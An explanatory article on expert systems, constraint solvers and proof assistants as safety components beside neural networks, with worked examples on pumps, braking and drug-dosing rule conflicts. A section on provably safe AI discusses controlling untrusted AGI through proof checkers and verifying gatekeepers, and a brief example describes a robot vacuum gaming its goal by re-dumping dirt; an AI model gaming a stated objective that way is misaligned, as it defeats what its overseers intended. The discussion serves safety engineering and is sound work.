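# Solvers, provers and expert systems as safety components alongside neural networks

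## What solvers, provers and expert systems are

Symbolic AI is the branch of artificial intelligence whose programs reach conclusions by manipulating explicit rules, facts or formulas. Its main products are expert systems, which apply rules drawn from human expertise to the facts of a case; constraint solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of conditions or report that none exist; and proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs written by people or AI. Neural networks now lead the field, but engineers still often use symbolic programs in or around safety-relevant components, which are parts of a system that can contribute to harm if their output is wrong or that are meant to prevent harm.

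Expert systems came first. In the mid-1960s, Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL at Stanford, a program that worked out the structure of unknown organic compounds from laboratory measurements. MYCIN, its offshoot in the 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics. Many companies adopted expert systems in the 1980s, but giving them general common sense would have required an impractically large collection of rules. Neural networks disappointed in the same period, and Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI* describes the long "winter" of reduced interest and funding that followed. Around 2000, better algorithms made solvers for logical formulas orders of magnitude faster, and hardware and software designers began using them to look for errors. Neural networks became the dominant approach in the 2010s, once there were huge datasets and enough computing power to train them.

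### The same decision by rule and by network

Take a car that has to decide whether it is raining. Platzer (2024), in *Intersymbolic AI*, uses rain and wet roads to contrast the two kinds of AI. The symbolic version needs one rule, that rain makes the road wet, and one observation, that the road is not wet. From these it follows that it is not raining:

(rain → wet) ∧ ¬wet → ¬rain

The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Every symbol has a meaning, and the step is valid whatever "rain" and "wet" stand for. If the conclusion is false, either the rule or the observation was false, so an engineer knows to check those two. For instance, the road in a tunnel stays dry when it rains, so the engineer would add a condition to the rule.

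A neural network can make the decision directly from camera images. The image enters as a list of numbers x, and each layer of the network turns its input into f(Ax + b), where A is a matrix of weights, b a list of offsets and f a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights and offsets until the outputs match the labels, "raining" or "not raining", that people have given to a large set of photographs. No single weight corresponds to "wet", and nobody can read a decision rule off the matrices. In Platzer's example, every rainy photograph was taken at night and every dry one during the day. The network may then learn to detect darkness instead of rain and still classify every photograph correctly. Validating it on photographs held back from the same set does not expose the error, because they share the flaw.

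The rule also has a weakness, because it needs something else to supply the fact that the road is not wet. Getting that fact from a camera image is a job for a neural network, as Platzer acknowledges, and writing down everything a driver assumes about the world is close to infeasible. So one machine often combines both techniques, using the network to turn pixels into facts and then applying the rules to those facts.

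### Expert systems

An expert system has two main parts, a knowledge base and an inference engine (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*). The knowledge base holds some facts, but mostly rules of the form "if A and B, then C". The inference engine is a general-purpose program that applies the rules to each case. Because the two are separate, an expert can change a rule without changing the engine.

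Consider a rule base for a pressurised tank, with three rules:

1. If the pressure reading is above 8 bar, then the tank is over pressure.
2. If the tank is over pressure and the relief valve is shut, then the tank may rupture.
3. If the tank may rupture, then stop the feed pump.

Forward chaining starts from the facts. The engine receives a reading of 9 bar and a signal that the relief valve is shut. Rule 1 applies and adds the fact that the tank is over pressure. Both conditions of rule 2 then hold, so the engine adds the fact that there is a risk of rupture, and rule 3 stops the pump. The engine continues until no rule adds anything new.

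Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether the pump should stop. The engine looks for a rule with that conclusion and finds rule 3, which requires a risk of rupture. Rule 2 establishes that risk if the pressure is excessive and the valve is shut. To check the pressure, the engine applies rule 1 and fetches the reading. If the reading is 6 bar, rule 1 fails and the search ends without checking the valve.

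Given the same facts, the two methods reach the same conclusion about the pump, but they suit different jobs. Forward chaining suits a stream of sensor data. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining because it had to collect its data by asking a physician questions, which is why Buchanan and Shortliffe sometimes call it an "evidence-gathering program". With either method, the chain of rules also serves as an explanation. The MYCIN team first considered using a large network of linked concepts, but chose rules partly because the project's two infectious-disease and pharmacology specialists could follow and criticise a chain of them.

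The engine cannot ensure that its rules are true. MYCIN's rules were largely heuristics, which often work but carry no guarantee, and many concluded only that there was "evidence" for something. In the tank example, the engine could run flawlessly even if the rule were wrong and the true danger point were 7 bar.

### Solvers and proof assistants

A SAT solver ("SAT" is short for satisfiability) takes a formula whose variables are only true or false. It answers one question: is there a way to set the variables that makes the whole formula true? Suppose a plant has two pumps. Let x be true when pump 1 runs and y when pump 2 runs, and write ∨ for "or". The designers want three things:

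1. x ∨ y: at least one pump runs.
2. x ∨ ¬y: pump 2 never runs without pump 1.
3. ¬x ∨ y: pump 1 never runs without pump 2.

This is easy by hand. If x were false, requirement 1 would make y true and requirement 2 would make y false, which is impossible, so x is true. Requirement 3 then makes y true as well. Both pumps running is the only solution, and a solver would report "sat" (satisfiable) together with those values. Now an electrician points out that the supply cannot carry both pumps at once, which adds a fourth requirement, ¬x ∨ ¬y. Each of the four possible settings breaks something:

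| Pump 1 (x) | Pump 2 (y) | Requirement it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| on | on | 4: never both at once |
| on | off | 3: pump 1 never without pump 2 |
| off | on | 2: pump 2 never without pump 1 |
| off | off | 1: at least one runs |

The answer is now "unsat" (unsatisfiable), meaning that no values satisfy the conditions. Solvers reach this answer without writing out the table. They set some of the values, deduce what follows, and undo choices that lead to a contradiction.

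An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") answers the same question about formulas that also contain numbers, arrays or a computer's fixed-width integers. It is a SAT solver with added theories, each a set of rules for one such domain. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (de Moura and Bjørner, 2011) gives a small example in which a number a must not be at least 3, but must be at least 3 or at least 5. The SAT part treats "a ≥ 3" and "a ≥ 5" as unrelated true-or-false variables and finds a solution in which the first is false and the second true. The arithmetic part rejects that solution because no number is both below 3 and at least 5. It passes the conflict back as an extra condition, and the SAT part then finds no other solution, so the solver returns "unsat".

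Answer-set solvers take rules like those of an expert system but compute which sets of conclusions the rules justify. The difference lies mainly in how they treat the word "not". In an example from *Answer Set Programming at a Glance* (Brewka, Eiter and Truszczyński, 2011), a light is on if the power is on and the lamp is not broken. Here "not broken" means only that no rule or fact gives a reason to think the lamp is broken. Given that the power is on, the solver concludes that the light is on. Under another rule, a lightning strike breaks the lamp unless there is a lightning rod. If the fact that lightning struck is added, the solver withdraws its conclusion about the light, but restores it if a lightning rod is added too. Engineers can therefore state defaults and exceptions without listing every case.

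A set of rules may have several answer sets or none. For example, the rules "the valve is open if it is not closed" and "the valve is closed if it is not open" have two answer sets, one with the valve open and one with it closed. Every conclusion in an answer set needs support that doesn't depend on the conclusion itself. If the rules allow a high salary only through an education and an education only through a high salary, the solver derives neither.

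A proof assistant checks whether a given proof establishes a given statement. The best known are Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. People or AI systems write the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects the proof. Much of the surrounding software helps the author find proofs. Users do not need to trust this software, since the kernel rejects any invalid proof it produces, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains. Proof assistants can handle a far wider range of statements than SAT or SMT solvers because the machine does not have to find the proof by itself, but a person or an AI system has to write it.

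### What a correct answer depends on

Each of these programs uses a specification, an exact statement of what a component must or must not do. A specification for a search routine could be "every read from the array falls within its bounds", whereas "the search routine is safe" would be too vague. The most useful thing a solver returns is often a counterexample, a set of concrete values that violates the specification.

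De Moura and Bjørner give the example of a routine that searches a sorted array by repeatedly computing the midpoint between a low and a high position. It starts by adding the two positions. If both are 2³⁰, their sum is 2³¹, which does not fit in a signed 32-bit integer and wraps round to −2³¹. The midpoint is then negative, and the program reads outside the array. A solver finds those values only if the formula describes 32-bit integers. If the engineer has modelled the positions as ordinary whole numbers, which never wrap round, the formula leaves out the bug and the tool passes the program.

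The same limit applies to proof assistants. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of The Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that somebody has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement". It is easy to make mistakes in the assumptions. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) points out that Lean's kernel checks that the conclusion follows from the stated hypotheses, so it accepts a theorem that assumes more than it should.

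If the specification is right, how far a tool can be trusted depends on its soundness and completeness. A tool is sound if it never accepts a false claim, such as that an unsafe system is safe. It is complete if it can establish every true claim of the kind it handles. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Soundness matters more for safety work, because a sound but incomplete tool errs by failing to approve something that was fine. Such errors waste time, reduce coverage and sometimes rule out a usable design, but they don't let an unsafe system through.

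Every soundness claim depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the result to hold. This can include the checker, the compiler, the program that reads the input, the specification and the hardware. For example, the developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, have used Isabelle to prove properties of its C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof assumes to be correct: about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware, and the behaviour of any device that writes to memory directly. The developers also have to assume that Isabelle checked the proof correctly, but they consider the other assumptions much more likely to cause problems.

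### Why "unsat" is harder to trust than "sat"

Engineers who use a solver for verification usually have it search for a violation of the specification. The formula combines a description of the system with the condition that the specification fails. "Sat" then means that a violation exists, and the values the solver returns are the counterexample. "Unsat", the result engineers hope for, normally means that no violation exists.

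These two answers come with very different evidence. Anyone can check a "sat" answer by putting its values back into the formula. With both pumps on, the first three requirements each come out true. Even for a formula with a million variables, the check takes a single pass. It exposes wrong values immediately, so nobody has to trust the solver, however large or buggy it is.

When a solver answers "unsat", it returns only that word. As Philipp (2026) writes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, "there is nothing to inspect". For two pumps, a sceptic can check all four rows of the table. For 100 variables the table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and by 2011 solvers were handling formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. The organisers of the first SAT competitions ran into this problem. If one solver reported "sat" and another "unsat" on the same formula, they could test the values from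 the first. If the values worked, the second solver was wrong. If they failed, the first solver was wrong, but the organisers still did not know whether the second was right.

With answer-set solvers, too, a proposed answer set is fairly easy to check. It is harder to check that no answer set exists, or that no better solution exists, because that means confirming that the search missed nothing.

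A wrong "unsat" is therefore a false proof of safety that the user has no reason to question. Philipp found inputs on which z3, a widely used SMT solver, and clasp, an answer-set solver, wrongly reported "unsat". The main remedy is to have the solver write out its reasoning as a certificate, which a separate and much simpler program can check.

### Three jobs for a symbolic program

A symbolic program can make a decision itself, guard another component that makes it, or help engineers verify a component before it goes into use. The same technique can fill more than one of these roles. MYCIN, for example, grew out of a plan for a guard that would monitor physicians' antibiotic prescriptions and warn about inappropriate ones. The Stanford group soon realized that such a program would need expertise in choosing antibiotics anyway. They built MYCIN to give advice instead, partly because this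 avoided having to link three separate hospital computers.

When the program makes the decisions, as in the tank example, a wrong rule leads directly to a wrong action. When the program is a guard, harm takes two failures, because the main component has to propose something dangerous and the guard has to allow it. Platzer describes several systems in which a neural network learns to control a vehicle or another physical machine, while a symbolic check derived from a proof about how the machine moves decides whether to allow each action. A guard can also err by refusing an action. Whether that is harmless depends on the machine, since a robot arm is usually safe when stationary but an aircraft that ignores a climb command may not be.

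When the program is used as a verification tool, it does not run as part of the finished system. Engineers have used logical proof to establish safety properties of ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and found bugs in it in the process. An error in verification may go unnoticed for years. If the tool wrongly reports that no violation exists, a defective component enters service with evidence in its favour, and people may drop the tests that would have caught the defect.

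In all three jobs, the symbolic program has bugs of its own. Even programs built only to catch errors in other programs have them. Besides the faulty solvers, Philipp found soundness defects in three proof checkers, including drat-trim, which checks the certificates that SAT solvers produce.

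## Deciding which part of a system should be symbolic

Engineers usually choose between symbolic and neural methods separately for each part of a machine, and different parts can need different methods. For example, a warehouse robot that carries shelves among people has one part that recognises people in camera images, another that plans the route, and a third that decides when to brake.

The case for making a part symbolic has five premises: someone can state the requirement exactly; people can read the rules and change them one at a time; a proof covers every input in the model, while tests cover only samples; a separate program can check a solver's answer; and expert knowledge can substitute for scarce data. There are serious objections to all five, and how strong they are depends on the part.

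### Stating the requirement

A usable requirement for the brake is that the robot stops before it reaches any obstacle its sensors report. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay by Galois, a company that does formal verification (checking a system against a specification by mathematical proof), describes the most useful specifications as mathematically clean and easy to reason about. They cover what happens at a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings. Designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and small operating-system cores such as seL4 have specifications like this, and formal verification has succeeded on them.

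Most systems have no settled definition of correct behaviour. Galois spent several years trying to define the PDF document format for DARPA, the US defence research agency. This was hard despite PDF's well-kept standard and many implementations, because users blame the reading program when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files in a slightly different way. In a large collection of PDFs, most files were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The project's specification matched neither the behaviour of real readers nor any settled view of correct behaviour.

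A requirement can also be exact and wrong. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. No proof would catch this mistake, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept must be incomplete.

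It is best to specify only part of what a system should do. The compiler for the programming language Rust, for example, guarantees that a program in its safe subset makes no memory errors, whatever the program is for. Galois thinks most systems have a core that obeys some formal specification, surrounded by behaviour that nobody has thought through. So "the robot is safe around people" is useless as a specification, but a requirement that it stop in time is fine. That requirement helps only as far as it covers the ways people get hurt, though, since a robot that always stops in time can still drop a shelf on someone.

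### Reading and changing the rules

If the robot should keep further away from ladders, an engineer can add a rule for that. Changing a neural network usually means retraining it, which may cause errors in cases it used to get right. Rules appealed to the MYCIN team largely because they could be changed individually, and the team's medical specialists could criticise them one by one.

The advantage shrinks as the rule base grows. Platzer concedes that symbolic programs are interpretable in principle but not always at the scale an application needs. One reason is that each exception changes what other rules imply. We would normally conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, but that is wrong if Tweety is a penguin, and right again if the penguin has a jet pack. A base of 300 rules has 44,850 pairs that might interact, which is more than anyone will read through.

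Even in a large rule base, an engineer can trace a wrong conclusion back to the rules that produced it, and a program can search for contradictions, because each rule has a meaning. Neither is possible in the same way with the weights of a large language model, which Platzer put at up to a trillion in 2024. Engineers still have reason to keep rule bases small. If a rule base needs new exceptions every month, the requirement was probably never exact, and that part of the system may be better suited to learning.

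### What a proof covers

Suppose the robot moves at speed v, takes time t to react and then brakes with deceleration b. It stops short of an obstacle at distance d if

v·t + v²/(2b) < d

A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of a quarter of a second and a deceleration of 2 m/s², needs 1.5 metres to stop: 0.5 metres while it reacts and 1 metre while it brakes. Testing it at a hundred speeds would not establish its stopping distance at the speeds in between. A proof from the equations of motion covers every speed, delay and distance.

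Now someone spills oil, and b falls to 1 m/s². The robot needs 2.5 metres to stop, so if it started braking 1.6 metres from a person, it hits them. The proof is still valid, but its assumption of a dry floor is now false. Russell and colleagues give the general form of such a theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A verified machine can do harm because φ is false in the real world, as it is here, or because ψ was the wrong requirement.

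Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to illustrate the gap between verifying software and proving that a mission will succeed. The rover's engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the rover would land, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

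A model can be useful without being exact, however. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that it only has to be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do and perhaps more. A model that puts an upper limit of 50 degrees on the temperature can be right without predicting the temperature. For the robot, the engineers could assume a deceleration of at least 1 m/s² and leave 2.5 metres everywhere. This would make the robot slower, and they would still need evidence that no floor in the building is too slippery for that deceleration. The proof is useful because it reduces a vague worry about collisions to a claim about floors that someone can check by measurement, but the assurance it gives is only as reliable as those measurements.

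### Finding an answer and checking it

A simple program can check a solver's certificate, and that program can be very short. Metamath, a system for formal proofs, has a checker of about 300 lines of Python whose running time is proportional to the length of the proof. A neural network's answer normally comes with no comparable certificate. If a network classifies an image as containing no people, the only way to check is to examine the image.

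But the solver has to find the answer first. A controller with ten components of ten states each has 10¹⁰ combined states, and one with twenty such components has 10²⁰. Platzer notes that, outside a few special cases, proof search either takes at least exponential time or is undecidable, meaning no program can settle every case. A network in training tends to improve steadily with more computing power, but more computing power does not make up for a wrong search strategy.

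Typical cases are easier than the worst case, and solvers do settle very large industrial formulas. The timing of the search matters more to the engineer. If a solver runs out of time during design, nothing has been approved, so the team loses a few days and tries another formulation. On a moving robot, a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one. This favours doing the hard search before deployment and leaving the machine with something quick to evaluate, such as the stopping formula.

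### Expert knowledge and raw data

*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) lists two of the main limits of neural networks as their need for large datasets and the difficulty of giving them expert knowledge that the data do not reflect. To learn the pressure at which a tank fails, a network might need many examples of ruptured tanks, which no plant operator wants to collect. An engineer who already knows that pressure can write it down as a rule.

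Developers can build rules into a network, for instance by penalising it during training whenever it breaks one. Belle and Marcus point out that the network may still break the rule after training. A limit that must always hold should therefore be enforced outside the network.

Rules are very poor at interpreting camera images. A black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels can take 2²⁵⁶ forms, about 10⁷⁷, and no expert can define in terms of pixels which of them show a person. Free text is nearly as hard. No symbolic method solves this problem well, so the rules have to take facts such as "person, 3 metres ahead" from a neural network. The network's mistakes then carry over to the rules, so if it misses the person, the stopping rule is not triggered.

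### The argument for provably safe systems

Some researchers want to use proof for far more than a few well-chosen parts of a system. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that it is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at almost any mental task. However intelligent a system becomes, they write, it cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. People can therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and the proof that it is safe, as long as the AI cannot alter the proof checker. Secure hardware would run only code that came with such a proof, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would likewise not operate without one.

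They support the word "only" with Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful adversary may well find. The inference works for a formal description of a machine, but it doesn't establish that the description matches the machine or that the proof is short enough for anyone to find.

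Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that most powerful systems in use will not be neural networks. They think a network's advantage is in learning, and that an AI could then write what it has learned as ordinary code that people can verify. They admit that this may require an AI that is already AGI, which could be too late. Their alternative is to have another AI extract the algorithm from the trained network. They list hardware proofs and trustworthy sensors as unsolved problems.

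*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turns related ideas into a broader framework with three components. A world model predicts the effects of an AI's output, a safety specification defines what is acceptable, and a verifier checks the output against both.

The critics mostly accept the logic but dispute the inputs. Dickson uses the example of the DNA machine, where proving a sequence harmless would require predicting its effect on a human body. A body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The model would also need starting data, and when Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the result took up 1.4 petabytes. Even with a finished proof, the buyer would have to establish that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defect or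 hidden backdoor. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part framework has only moved the problem, since someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that human-readable software will ever match learning at the things learning does best.

Ammann replies that Dickson demands too much precision. One could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a body, by comparing each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. Such a test would wrongly block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that it is beyond current capabilities. It would also miss another danger on Dickson's list, a harmful sequence inserted directly into human cells. A commenter on *In response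 to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible.

The two sides disagree less about where to start than their rhetoric suggests. Ammann recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and software security, but considers it unpromising for chatbots because nobody can specify safety for open-ended conversation. Dickson expects formal tools to keep improving vehicles and code. Funding has shifted in the same direction. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a programme that aimed to build consensus on deploying powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, and its applications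 begin with cybersecurity, where it can build on an earlier DARPA project. In that project, verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. For an engineer today, the strong argument is a reason to look for parts with good specifications and good models, but not to expect a proof that a whole AI system is safe.

### Donaldson's four problems of scale

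A part can satisfy every premise and still take too much work to verify. Donaldson (2026) blames the limited use of formal methods on four separate problems of scale. Donaldson is a computer scientist at Imperial College London who worked mainly on formal methods for about twelve years before turning to automated testing.

Proofs can be much longer than the code they verify. The seL4 core has 8,700 lines of C, and its main proofs run to about 165,000 lines, or 19 for every line of code. CompCert, a verified C compiler, needed more than five lines of proof per line of compiler. Adding one feature to seL4 also required about a person-year of re-verification. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis predicted this problem in 1979, writing that a modified program might be no easier to verify than the original.

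Automatic tools avoid the manual proofs, but their algorithms reach their limits as the number of states explodes. How much a shortcut helps depends on the system's structure. If eight identical machines are all connected to one another, a tool can treat rearrangements of them as the same case and reduce the number of states by a factor of up to 40,320. If the machines form a ring, the factor is about eight. Donaldson's own tool, GPUVerify, looked for data races, in which two threads of a program on a graphics processor use the same memory location without coordinating and at least one of them writes to it. Thousands of threads run at once, but a race involves only two, so the tool checked an arbitrary pair and assumed that the others might do anything to shared memory. It handled most real benchmark programs, but it raised false alarms wherever safety depended on what other threads had written.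 Solvers caused a further problem because an irrelevant edit can make a previously successful proof fail.

Researchers tend to demonstrate verification methods on toy languages, but real code has macros, inline assembly and unusual build systems. Few engineers know how to use a proof assistant, and it is hard to divide a proof among those who do because a small change to the code can break a large part of the proof.

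Language models have changed much of this. They can propose many proofs, and a proof assistant's kernel rejects the invalid ones, so a hallucinated proof wastes time but cannot establish a false result. Donaldson dates the step change to the models of late 2025 and used one to complete a sizeable proof in Lean, with no previous experience of the language. The models also write the missing tools, repair proofs after the code has changed, and help newcomers learn. They do not remove the algorithmic limits, because they cannot make a system's state space smaller, but they can take over chores such as adjusting solver settings when a verification breaks.

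It is therefore worth revisiting a judgement made before 2026 that part of a system would take too much work to prove, but not a judgement that it was impossible to specify. Galois predicts that once proofs take little work, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and operating-system core, and then get stuck. Donaldson recommends reviewing and testing specifications more carefully now that AI writes the proofs, because a checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification.

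### Combining the two

Platzer proposes combining symbolic AI and learning deliberately. Symbolic methods would handle parts that have a clear meaning or where a correct outcome is crucial. Learning would handle parts where nobody can define the expected behaviour or where an explicit solution is impractical. One example is the learned vehicle controllers whose every action has to pass a symbolic check. Platzer calls it naive to hope that the strengths will add up and the weaknesses cancel. Belle and Marcus also favour combination, but warn that it adds complexity and does not guarantee trustworthiness.

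Platzer's position differs from Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, in which networks help build the final system but mostly do not run in it. Platzer's is the practical one for machines that need to see, because engineers still have no good way to write image recognition by hand.

Symbolic methods can apply to unexpected parts of a system. Donaldson and colleagues are working on verified software for running language models. Nobody can specify what a good answer from a chatbot is, but the calculation that produces its next word is an exact mathematical function of the model's weights and the preceding text. The software that performs this calculation for thousands of customers at once therefore has a precise specification, and a proof could rule out errors that come from the software rather than the model.

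By the same reasoning, a network should handle the warehouse camera and a rule should handle the brake. Either could plan the route, but if a network proposes it, a rule must be able to veto any step that breaks the stopping requirement. The table covers other parts in the same way. If several rows describe the same part, that part may be worth splitting further.

| Feature of the part | Choice it favours | Main risk |
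| --- | --- | --- |
| People agree on an exact requirement, and the inputs are numbers or facts | Symbolic | The requirement leaves out a way of causing harm |
| Accidents are too rare to learn from, but experts understand the mechanism | Symbolic | The experts' rules are wrong or miss a case |
| The physics is known only roughly | Symbolic, with a cautious model | Real conditions fall outside the model, or the margins make the machine too slow to use |
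| The inputs are images, sound or free text | Neural | The network fails on inputs unlike its training data |
| People can recognise a right answer but cannot define one | Neural | The network learns a shortcut that fits only the examples |
| The inputs are raw, but the action has an exact limit | Mixed: a network perceives or proposes, and a rule limits the action | The rule acts on a false fact from the network |
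| The rules keep needing new exceptions | Mixed: learning for the bulk, with a few firm limits as rules | Harm occurs in cases that the firm limits do not cover |
| The requirement is exact, but the proof is long | Mixed: a language model writes the proof before deployment, and a proof checker tests it | The proof establishes the wrong statement |
| Harm depends on what people do with the output | Neural, with extensive testing and rules for narrow prohibitions | No proof covers the harm as a whole |

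## Building a rule base and checking it for conflicts and gaps

Once an engineer has decided that rules should control part of a system, someone has to write those rules and keep them correct for as long as the system runs. The work has six steps:

1. Elicit the rules from experts and written guidelines.
2. Write them in a fixed vocabulary, in which every term has one meaning and a listed set of values.
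3. Check the rules against each other for contradictions and gaps.
4. Test them on past cases that experts have judged.
5. Deploy them with a log of every firing and every edit.
6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 after every change, including changes to other systems that supply the facts.

Much of the evidence on problems in building and checking rule bases comes from medicine. Hospitals use clinical decision support, software that shows staff an alert or recommendation about a particular patient. Most of this software consists of rule-based expert systems, according to *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* (2025).

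### Eliciting the rules and fixing the vocabulary

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe explained in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (1982) that errors can enter at every stage between the expert and the program. The expert's knowledge may be incomplete or partly wrong. An expert who doesn't understand computers and an engineer who doesn't know medicine may misunderstand each other, and often neither notices until the program makes a mistake. Spelling and syntax errors are also frequent.

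*Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System* (Marcolino, Rezende and colleagues, 2026) describes how Brazilian researchers built a system for warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose needs constant adjustment. They worked out treatment protocols with three separate clinical teams, then had clinicians use the data-entry forms for eight months, in 4,022 consultations, before the program gave any advice. The forms made critical values such as the weekly dose mandatory. The researchers therefore knew what clinicians actually entered before they added the system's 210 recommendations.

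Carelessly defined terms can cause errors even when the logic of the rules is right. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which alerts misfired or failed to fire because of how the rules handled the route by which a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug does not reach the whole body, so a rule about tablets could also fire for eye drops.

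### Five structural faults

A program can look for the following faults without knowing any medicine. Most of the checks are questions for a solver.

| Fault | Meaning | How to find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict | Two rules apply to the same case and give incompatible conclusions | Ask for a case that meets the conditions of both; "sat" means a conflict |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule would change nothing | Ask for a case that obeys all the other rules but breaks this one; "unsat" means the rule is redundant |
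| Subsumption | Two rules have the same conclusion, but one has extra conditions | Ask for a case that meets the narrower rule's conditions but not the broader rule's; "unsat" means subsumption |
| Circularity | A chain of rules leads back to its own starting point | Draw an arrow from each rule to every rule that uses its conclusion, and look for a loop |
| Missing case | No rule applies to a case that needs a decision | Ask for a case that meets no rule's conditions; "sat" means a gap |

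*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) proves that a rule is redundant if and only if the redundancy query returns "unsat". It also gives a query for a more serious kind of conflict, in which triggering a given rule always breaks some rule in the set.

Suwa and colleagues built a rule checker for ONCOCIN, a successor to MYCIN that advised on cancer treatment. The checker listed every combination of conditions in a table rather than using a solver. The table for one drug's dose had three conditions with two values each, giving eight combinations. In it, the checker found a pair of redundant rules, a pair of conflicting rules and two combinations with no rule. For each gap, it could draft the missing rule in English, leaving the dose blank for the expert to fill in.

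Suwa and colleagues checked for several kinds of fault but regarded only conflict as always an error. Redundant rules do no harm until someone edits one and forgets the other, except in a system that adds up evidence, as MYCIN did, where they count the same evidence twice. Some apparent gaps need no rule because the combination of conditions never occurs. For example, no patient is both an infant and an alcoholic. An expert therefore has to review what the checker reports. This review can also improve how the conditions are defined. When the checker proposed a rule for a meaningless combination, the team realised that several yes/no conditions were really different values of one condition.

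Later checkers covered more faults. Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues wrote CHECK for an expert-system tool at Lockheed and described it in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (1987). CHECK also looked for illegal values, conditions that nothing could satisfy and conclusions that no chain of rules could reach. A misspelt term can cause any of these faults.

A backward-chaining engine may run forever on circular rules, but a forward-chaining engine does not have this problem. In an example from *Fuzzy Petri Nets for Human Behavior Verification and Validation* (2013), P₁ implies P₂, P₂ implies P₃, and P₃ implies P₁. To establish P₁, a backward-chaining engine looks for P₃, then P₂, then P₁ again. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) uses a more thorough method, which first splits the rules into simpler ones, turning six rules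 into twelve. A program then builds a graph of the sets of facts that the rules can produce and searches it for loops, contradictions, redundancy and gaps.

### A dosing example

The following example rules concern an imaginary drug and have no clinical value. Kidney function is given as a number, and lower numbers mean worse function.

- R1: If kidney function is below 30, give half the dose.
- R2: If the infection is severe, give the full dose.
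- R3: If the patient is over 80 and kidney function is at least 30, give three-quarters of the dose.

Each rule looks reasonable by itself. An engineer uses a solver to check whether two rules can prescribe different doses for the same patient. Using the kind of search that the next section explains, the solver finds a patient with kidney function of 25 and a severe infection, for whom R1 prescribes half the dose and R2 the full dose. The engineer then uses the solver to look for a patient to whom no rule applies, and it finds a 60-year-old with kidney function of 60 and a non-severe infection.

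These rules divide patients into only eight groups, so a table can show them all. The last column gives the dose after the repair described below.

| Kidney function below 30 | Severe infection | Over 80 | Rules that apply | Dose after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | R1 and R2: conflict | half |
| yes | yes | no | R1 and R2: conflict | half |
| yes | no | yes | R1 | half |
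| yes | no | no | R1 | half |
| no | yes | yes | R2 and R3: conflict | full |
| no | yes | no | R2 | full |
| no | no | yes | R3 | three-quarters |
| no | no | no | none: gap | full |

The solver returns one patient at a time, so the engineer has to repeat the query after each repair until the answer is "unsat". If the engineer repaired only the clash between R1 and R2, an 85-year-old with a severe infection and kidney function of 50 would still get two different doses.

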